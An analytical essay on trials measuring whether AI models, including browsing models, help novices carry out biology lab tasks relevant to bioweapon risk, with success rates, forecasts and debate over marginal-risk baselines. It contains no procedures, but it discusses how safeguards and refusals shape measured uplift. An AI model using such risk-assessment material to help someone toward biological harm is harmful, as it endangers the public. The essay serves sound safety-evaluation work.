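Active Site lists the permitted models in detail but does not say whether they could search the web. The ordinary chat products had search features by then, so some of the models probably could. The trial measures what AI adds to internet access, but it cannot separate the effect of the models' own browsing from the effect of their knowledge and reasoning.

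### Small differences on most tasks

The table gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

| Task | Internet-only group | AI group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
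| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Five people in the internet-only group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have been ahead.

The strongest evidence that AI helped is for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after random assignment.

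After the trial, Active Site combined the results from all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. Active Site estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site concluded that AI probably gave a modest benefit and that an average effect above 2.6 was unlikely. The interval for a typical task also includes the possibility that AI made success about a quarter less likely.

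The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. Active Site divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the internet-only group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carried through. A separate analysis avoided this problem by counting only the furthest step each person reached. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI had helped people get further.

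### Why so few people finished

Active Site used pilot simulations to plan the size of its trial. It expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give it a 90% chance of detecting that difference. It recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

| Core task | Expected, internet only | Actual, internet only | Expected, AI | Actual, AI |
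|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| **All three** | **18.8%** | **6.6%** | **40.4%** | **5.2%** |

The forecast of how well the internet-only group would grow cells was close. The largest forecasting error was on DNA assembly, where Active Site had expected AI to help most. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so those who took longer to grow cells had less time for the virus.

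With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on the core tasks, which would have meant 12.3% of the AI group finishing instead of 6.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting a full doubling of the completion rate, it would have needed about 250 people in each group.

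Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet-only group | AI group |
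|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between the types of forecaster could be due to chance. Their overestimate is a reason for caution about assessments in which experts judge how much a model would help a beginner. AI companies have relied on such judgements when they had no trial.

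Scientists normally acquire the tacit knowledge needed to grow cells from a colleague, who shows them how to keep the cells free of contamination and recognise when they look healthy. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells from websites and videos instead. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard, because misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them to the extent that many novices can learn one such skill in a few weeks, but more than nine in ten participants could not learn several in the eight weeks they had.

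### How participants used AI and the web

People in the AI group sent models an average of 23 messages a day and made fewer web searches than the internet-only group, so the models replaced some of their searching, as GPT-4 had in OpenAI's 2024 trial. The AI group spent more time with AI than on any single website, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The survey compared YouTube with each AI product separately, so the products of three companies split the votes for AI. Even so, it makes sense that people valued videos, which can show how to hold a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, whereas a model's written answer can only describe these things. Participants could have sent the models photographs of their work, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

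By the end, the internet-only group had become more confident that AI would have helped them, while the AI group had become less confident that it had helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Active Site attributes the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

In Active Site's study, heavier users of AI were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The UK AI Security Institute found more success among novices who used a model more. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because Active Site's interval includes a sizeable benefit from heavier use.

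### Bad advice from the models

The main follow-up to the trial in 2026 is a reanalysis of its records by SecureBio and RAND. In November, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had gone wrong. They concentrated on DNA assembly, in which participants first had to work out on a computer which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use, a step that needs no manual skill.

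In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested any materials requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed at the task. Many had also requested several extra pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones, although it had looked as though most failed for lack of hands-on skill.

| AI group on the DNA assembly task | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
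|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 (requested them) | 33 (used them) |
| Also used a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| **Success rate among those with a workable plan** | **21% (12 of 56)** | **41% (12 of 29)** |

Active Site had reported that models often gave wrong answers on this task, and that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet-only group but was no more likely to request the right ones. The recount suggests that these errors did more harm than the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift.

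That seems likely, but the 41% probably overstates how well the rest of the AI group would have done with good advice, because the 29 people with a workable plan may also have been more careful or capable in the laboratory. The figure also covers only people with AI. To know whether bad advice kept the AI group from having an advantage, a researcher would have to compare how often each group started work with an unworkable plan.

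The reanalysis is relevant to browsing because the step that went wrong mainly required analysis. Participants had the sequences they needed, and the models had to work out which pieces fitted together. A search tool would probably have helped less than better reasoning or software for comparing sequences.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos ran a much smaller experiment in which the model's browsing was explicitly part of the help participants received. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of biological laboratory work. They randomly assigned five to use the internet without AI and five to use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. They encouraged the AI group to use ChatGPT's deep research feature.

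The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. Everyone could make two attempts.

| Outcome | Internet-only group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Later test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first attempt gives the most favourable result for AI, but it is weak evidence. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. By the final test, the number of people who succeeded differed by one between the groups.

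The researchers also helped people in both groups who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting another question to ask ChatGPT. The help let the researchers observe every stage of the work, but it probably raised the success rates and may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but too few to be statistically significant.

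The observations of how people used the model are more informative than the scores. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak distracted volunteers and repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Deep research with o1 seemed to solve that problem, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A tool that collects more information can therefore be less useful to a beginner who needs one instruction at a time.

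The Los Alamos and Active Site tasks had opposite problems. Most of the Los Alamos internet-only group eventually finished, which left the AI group little room to do better. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. Active Site used such a task, but very few people completed it with AI either, so the trial could provide little information about the difference between the groups. A task that is hard without AI is useful only if the model can make it noticeably easier, and researchers may not know whether it can until the trial is over.

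As a remedy, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into stages and letting everyone attempt each stage, even after failing an earlier one. Active Site partly did this by letting people work on DNA assembly and cell growth at the same time. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. Detailed observation is valuable, but a developer deciding how strong its safeguards should be also needs a large comparison to estimate whether a model helps one more person in a hundred or one more in five.

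### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think Active Site tested the wrong people. They argue that experts matter more than novices and will benefit sooner, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. A developer that waits for a trial to show novice uplift might therefore respond long after a model has become useful to people with some training. Critics also point out that several past attackers were trained scientists. They think the people of most concern already have some of the necessary skills and lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

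The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause mass harm. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but if 200,000 of its residents had a doctorate in biology, the expected number among them would be only 0.2. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger.

This calculation is less reassuring about experts than it appears, because it assumes that they are no more likely than anyone else to have harmful intentions and that novices have a meaningful chance of success. If a novice's chance is close to zero, as the results for the full set of core tasks might suggest, experts could easily be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The argument about numbers becomes stronger as models improve, because even a small chance of success matters when many people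 might try.

Active Site offers some support for the critics' view of how people use AI. It suggests that novices may lack the knowledge to spot an incomplete answer or ask a good follow-up question, and that this may be one reason its results differ from those of studies in which AI helped trained scientists. It found no sign that previous biology experience changed the benefit from AI, but all its participants were novices, so it could not test whether experts would have gained more.

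Experts are harder to study because their abilities vary so much. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of practice would both count as experts, so random assignment can produce unequal groups unless the trial is large. Critics suggest a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half start with AI. Comparing each expert's two results removes the effect of differences in ability between experts. The design needs two tasks of equal difficulty, though, and what an expert learns from the first may help with the second.

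In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's authors also calls for studies of experts and recommends starting pilot studies now. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams of specialists and decide what counts as success for a project that has never been done before. The studies would also need closer oversight because their results could be dangerous. The evidence so far is limited because the internet-only groups in Anthropic's recent trials with biologists and chemists were very small.

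Active Site's trial also left out parts of a real project. It supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, tested each task separately, and simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. These choices made the work easier for both groups, so the success rates do not show how many novices could do it without such help. But the trial may have underestimated AI, because participants had only ordinary chat products and a short course in using them. Active Site warns against treating the results as a worst case. The trial also did not cover a novice who plans an experiment with AI and has more skilled people carry it out, a gap that *From Protocol to Pipette* identifies.

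### How quickly a trial goes out of date

AI companies released four leading models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, according to METR. The results came out six months after the last session. Newer models score well above o3, one of the trial's original models, on SecureBio's virology test. The absence of a significant benefit in summer 2025 is therefore weak evidence about today's models.

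The essay for METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the question sets that companies can apply to each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the essay's figures of about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so money is not the main obstacle. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, and few people have the necessary experience. Adding another model to an existing trial would cost relatively little, because most of the money goes to setting up the laboratory work and recruiting participants.

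A trial every six months could still come too late for some releases. If a later trial finds that a model greatly benefits novices, the company can strengthen the safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if the model is open-weight, like gpt-oss. The proposal therefore fits models whose release a company can reverse, and only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The essay also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

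Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the trial as a snapshot of 2025 and a baseline for later trials. The trial showed roughly how many novices can complete these tasks with only the internet, which had been a major point of disagreement. This result should stay useful for longer than the estimate of uplift, and researchers can use it to decide how many participants a new trial needs. A new trial would still need its own internet-only group, because its participants might be more able, and websites and videos change.

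Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since models have already stopped making some of the errors that spoiled people's work in 2025. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded.

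## Whether browsing adds only what is freely available

A common objection to treating web access as dangerous is that a model can only return what people could have found themselves. Researchers test this by including an internet-only group, but its setup has varied. The table compares nine trials.

| Trial | What the internet-only group could use | How researchers kept AI out of search | Could the AI group's model search? | Time allowed | Outcome |
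|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | English-language web, except the dark web | Unclear | Unclear | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Web | Banned AI answers and watched the experts' screens | No | Up to 5 hours | No significant difference after correction |
| Meta, 2024 | Web | Unclear | Yes, and it had a library of papers | 6 hours | No significant difference |
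| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | "Basic internet resources" | Unclear | Yes | Up to 2 days | Plans scored 25% without AI, 63% with it |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Web | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible procedure with AI |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Web | Unclear | Yes | Two attempts of about 3 days | 3 of 5 finished without AI, 4 of 5 with it |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Web | Links-only search page, otherwise trust | Yes | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
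| Active Site, 2026 | Web, with forums read-only | Firewalls | Unclear | Eight weeks | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Web | Unclear | Yes | 16 hours | 11.6 critical failures without AI, 4.3 with it |

The figure of 11.6 comes from the unofficial wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*.

Blocking AI matters because every lapse shrinks the measured uplift. Suppose that people in the internet-only group secretly use AI for a share *l* of their attempts, and that those attempts succeed as often as the AI group's. Then:

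**measured uplift = (1 − *l*) × true uplift**

If a tenth of the attempts involve AI, the uplift measured in the trial falls by a tenth. AI summaries in search results have a similar but probably smaller effect, because a summary helps less than a conversation does.

The time limit affects whether a trial counts speed as uplift. If a model only saves people reading time, the AI group may lead after five hours and lose its lead after five weeks. But if people without AI cannot use what they find, extra time won't help them much. On most tasks in the Scale AI study, the internet-only group's scores barely rose as people kept working, which fits the second case. But at Los Alamos, the internet-only group nearly caught up when everyone had a second attempt.

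The table cannot show what browsing contributed. Most of the trials with the clearest benefits used models that could search, but so did Meta's trial, which found no significant benefit. The trials also differed in their models, tasks and participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

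### The free-information argument

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything that a browsing model finds is public.
2. Anything public is already within a misuser's reach.
3. Therefore, browsing adds nothing to what a misuser can do.

A US government commission on biotechnology said in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon, because they provided no new information "beyond what is already available on the internet". Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) quote this statement in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* to support their own reading of the early trials. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that if an open model repeats biological information from Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk.

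Browsing finds only public material almost by definition, with minor exceptions such as a paper behind a subscription or a private library like the one Meta assembled. But the user receives an answer that the model wrote after reading the pages, and that answer may not appear on any of them.

ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on questions whose answers were sometimes spread across several publications, and experts found deep research better than o1 at connecting separate sources. So a browsing model can combine sources in ways that nobody has published, at least for ordinary scientific questions. A person might have combined the same papers, but that objection depends on the other premise, that people can already make use of whatever is public.

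The premise that browsing adds only what is freely available is weak. Skilled people from other fields did little better than guessing on GPQA, even with full web access. Virologists with web access answered most of the Virology Capabilities Test incorrectly. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, the method was already published, but biologists without the model made far more critical mistakes than those with it.

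Other results support the sceptics. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group used websites and videos to teach themselves to grow human cells. On Long-Form Virology, novices without AI did about as well as those with it once everyone had the key paper. So some public knowledge is within a beginner's reach, although even specialists can't reach all of it.

Whether information is within reach also depends on who is looking for it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack the skills for the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and use the same information more fully. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms, given their laboratories and staff. A trial with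 novices therefore tests the premise for only one kind of misuser.

### What has to happen after someone publishes a fact

To use published information, someone has to find it, distinguish it from similar material, understand it, combine it with other information and correct the resulting mistakes. The free-information argument rests on the assumption that these steps take no effort once the information exists. The next table lists the cases relevant to each step.

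| Step | Relevant case | What it suggests about browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures | Browsing added almost nothing to gpt-oss's score |
| Finding | Long-Form Virology, where everyone received the paper | The AI group had no overall lead when nobody needed to search |
| Selecting | People without AI in the Scale AI study, who could not tell which material mattered | A model that filters sources could help, but no trial isolated this |
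| Understanding | People with AI in the same study, who valued conceptual explanations most | A closed-book model might help just as much |
| Combining | Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial | The model helped a lot with a published method, but the share due to searching is unknown |
| Correcting | The Virology Capabilities Test, and DNA assembly at Active Site | Searching seldom settles a hard diagnosis, and models can add errors of their own |

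Finding documents is the step that depends most directly on browsing. For the later steps, a person could search by hand, paste a paper into a model that cannot browse and ask what it means. So even if the sceptics are right that a model's browsing adds little, they could still be wrong that the model itself adds little.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the information exists, and a person has a 70% chance of getting through each of the other five steps, given success at the earlier ones:

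**chance of a sound plan = finding × selecting × understanding × combining × correcting = 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%**

A perfect search tool would make the finding step certain to succeed and raise the overall chance of success to 24%. A model that improved all five steps to 90% would raise it to 59%, without revealing any unpublished facts. These percentages are invented, and real work is less orderly because someone who notices a mistake goes back and searches again. But modest improvements at several steps can help more than perfecting one.

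Even a model that did not improve anyone's chance of success could increase the danger if it led more people to try. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, separate these effects in a general formula for misuse:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

The uplift trials estimate only how much a model improves performance. Researchers recruit the participants and pay many of them, so the trials cannot test whether a tool that cuts a week of reading to an afternoon would lead more people to start. Gopal and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their approach to biological risk but found too little evidence to set a defensible numerical limit.

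### What the sceptics get right

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution was a way to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists without it. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The analyst then sets out the existing risk and defences, gives evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven studies of open models across several kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but is not necessarily wrong.

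Their framework sensibly places the burden of proof on those who claim that a model adds risk. A frightening transcript does not show that a model added anything, and the 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots had no internet-only group for comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, uses a similar test. The risks it says most need a company safety framework include those where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

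Using the framework means looking for evidence of a difference, not assuming that public information is harmless. The best evidence has changed since early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI trials, but later trials found large differences on written and computer-based tasks, with much less clear results in the laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues also relied on evidence that is now old. They listed three studies with an internet comparison, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and described all three as finding no significant increase. But their own table records a "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance for Anthropic's Claude 3. They also noted that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been involved in all three studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trials, so people with a shared background helped shape much of the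 early evidence.

Peppin and colleagues' argument about the later stages of misuse has held up better. Finding information is an early stage, and someone intending harm would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They wanted researchers to study how better access to information affects these later stages, which nobody had done at the time.

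Active Site's trial has since tested part of that link, and its result shows how tacit knowledge limits what a better plan can achieve. In the invented example, suppose that only one person in ten with a sound plan could carry it out by hand. The chance of success would then rise from 1.7% to 5.9%. The ratio would still be about 3.5, but the difference would shrink from 42 percentage points to about four.

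This is a reason to judge the risk by the absolute difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. But even a difference of four points is not reassuring when a single success could cause enormous harm.

Those who disagree with the sceptics argue that models can help people turn information into a working plan. Kapoor and colleagues list Sandbrink (2023) among the works arguing that open models could help people make bioweapons. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the early trials did not rule out future models improving people's ability to understand and combine biological information. The later trials suggest that this has happened. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".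 Such people can already search the literature, so if Anthropic is right, the help must go beyond access to public pages.

### Three meanings of "without the model"

Marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares the model with. The ordinary web is no longer an obvious choice, because search engines now include AI-written summaries and anyone can download capable models. The next table shows how the choice affects the result for a hypothetical model, assuming that half of the group using it succeeds.

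| Comparison group has | Share succeeding (invented) | Difference from the new model's 50% | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web without AI | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| The web with AI summaries | 28% | 22 points | 1.8 |
| The web and models already released | 45% | 5 points | 1.1 |

The web without AI is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. OpenAI, Scale AI and Active Site tried to create this baseline by keeping AI answers away from their internet-only groups. It is becoming artificial because few people now search without AI, and researchers have to block more of the ordinary web each year.

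The web with AI summaries is closer to what a person would use if they never opened a chatbot. None of the nine trials is known to have chosen this baseline deliberately, though some may have used it by default. It is an awkward baseline for a study of browsing because a model writes the summaries after reading web pages. As search engines improve, the internet-only group gets more of the benefit that the trial is meant to measure, so new browsing models would appear to add less even though the total help from AI had grown.

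Comparing a new model with those already available answers the narrower question of whether releasing it increases risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. It also says that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically. It recommends testing again when a developer changes a model's tools, which would include adding a browser after release.

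### Reflection AI's comparison with a released model

In 2026, Reflection AI tested its open model, Beam, against a baseline of Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. It recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical education and no more than an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no internet-only group. Participants had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological task, relying only on their assigned model.

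| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Only three of the 20 people scored above zero, and if the models were equally useful, chance would put at least two of those three in the Kimi group half the time. The trial is therefore almost no evidence that Beam is safer. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, and concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

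Beam added next to nothing for these ten people, and no internet-only group is needed to show this. A score cannot fall below zero, so Beam's average lead over any comparison group could have been at most 0.4 points.

The reason for the Beam trial's result is less clear. Beam had the highest score of 13 open models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so it did not lack relevant knowledge. But it refused 65% of the high-risk requests in a separate SecureBio test, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Reflection AI does not describe removing the model's refusals for the trial. The trial may therefore have measured the model's safeguards more than the help a determined user could get from it.

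Reflection AI also considered question tests and outside assessments, and rated Beam's added biological risk "immaterial" compared with existing open models. This is a reasonable claim about one release, but it does not show that the existing models are safe. When the next developer makes the same comparison, Beam will be one of the existing models.

### How small increases accumulate

A company that compares each new model only with the last one can miss the gradual build-up that led OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High. With risk ratios, the steps multiply:

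**total ratio = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ**

Suppose each new model makes people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. After five releases, people would be about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. A sixth release would bring the ratio to 3.0, above the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in 2025, even though each comparison with the previous model would show a ratio of only 1.2.

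The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a developer who keeps accepting small added risks could eventually release an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also describes this danger and reports that companies' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other models instead of the web has some value, but rejects the comparison as a basis for releasing one open model after another.

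Comparisons with competitors have the same problem, and a company has less control over them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to reduce its precautions if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

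The reasoning is partly sound, since strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an equally capable model has none. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can easily overestimate a competitor's model or overlook its safeguards. Total risk could also rise if more people used unsafe models, or if someone combined two models with different strengths. Combining models is particularly relevant to browsing, because a person could use one model to search the literature and another, with weaker safeguards, to work out what to do with the results.

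A fixed baseline would show the total increase in capability across releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the shifting baselines in AI with traditional safety practice, which considers the overall likelihood and severity of harm before and after precautions. Companies could compare each new model with both its predecessor and a fixed baseline. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. That comparison helps readers judge the new release, but they also need to know how much Mythos Preview added to what people could do using the web without AI. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview included an internet-only group, but that group had only six people.

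### A trial with three groups

Researchers could separate the effect of browsing from that of the model by randomly assigning people to three groups: one with the web only, one with the web and a closed-book model, and one with the web and the same model with browsing. None of the nine trials did this. OpenAI's 2024 trial had the first two groups, and several later trials had the first and third.

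All three groups would need the same tasks, time and training. All would have to use search engines without AI summaries, because those summaries could give people in the closed-book group a browsing model's help. Researchers should also record how often people in that group searched by hand and pasted pages into their model. The next table shows how to interpret some possible results, again with invented numbers.

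| Web only | Web and closed-book model | Web and browsing model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | The model helps only when it does the searching |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | The model helps, but its own searching adds nothing |
| 20% | 30% | 45% | The model helps, and its own searching adds more |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | The model helps, but searching makes it less useful |

If the closed-book and browsing groups both reached 40%, the sceptics would be right about browsing, but the model would still have doubled the success rate. The last result is also plausible, because people at Los Alamos complained that deep research's long answers slowed them down, and retrieved passages made some chemistry models less accurate.

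*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing three different conditions, which are people with conventional tools, AI working alone, and people working with AI. This design shows whether people add anything to the model. The paper also suggests varying retrieval, among other factors. Researchers could combine the two designs by running the closed-book and browsing models alone on the same tasks, which would need no extra participants. If browsing helped the model alone but did not help people using it, those people might be failing to recognise its better answers, as some novices did in the Scale AI study.

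Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift as a ratio. If nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. This warning is useful in a large trial but unreliable in a small one. If one person in ten could succeed with the web alone, a group of ten would still have no successes about 35% of the time.

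A trial with three groups would have to be large, because browsing probably contributes less than the whole model does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. For a rise from 40% to 50%, they would need about 385 in each group, or more than 1,100 altogether. Computer-based tasks would be the most practical place to start, since each person can attempt many of them.

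Showing that browsing adds nothing would be harder still. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers not to infer safety from a non-significant result, and to use an equivalence test instead. In this test, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider harmless and check whether the data rule out anything larger. If people succeeded 40% of the time with either model, a trial would need about 410 people in each of the two AI groups for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Ruling out a five-point difference would take about 1,650 in each.
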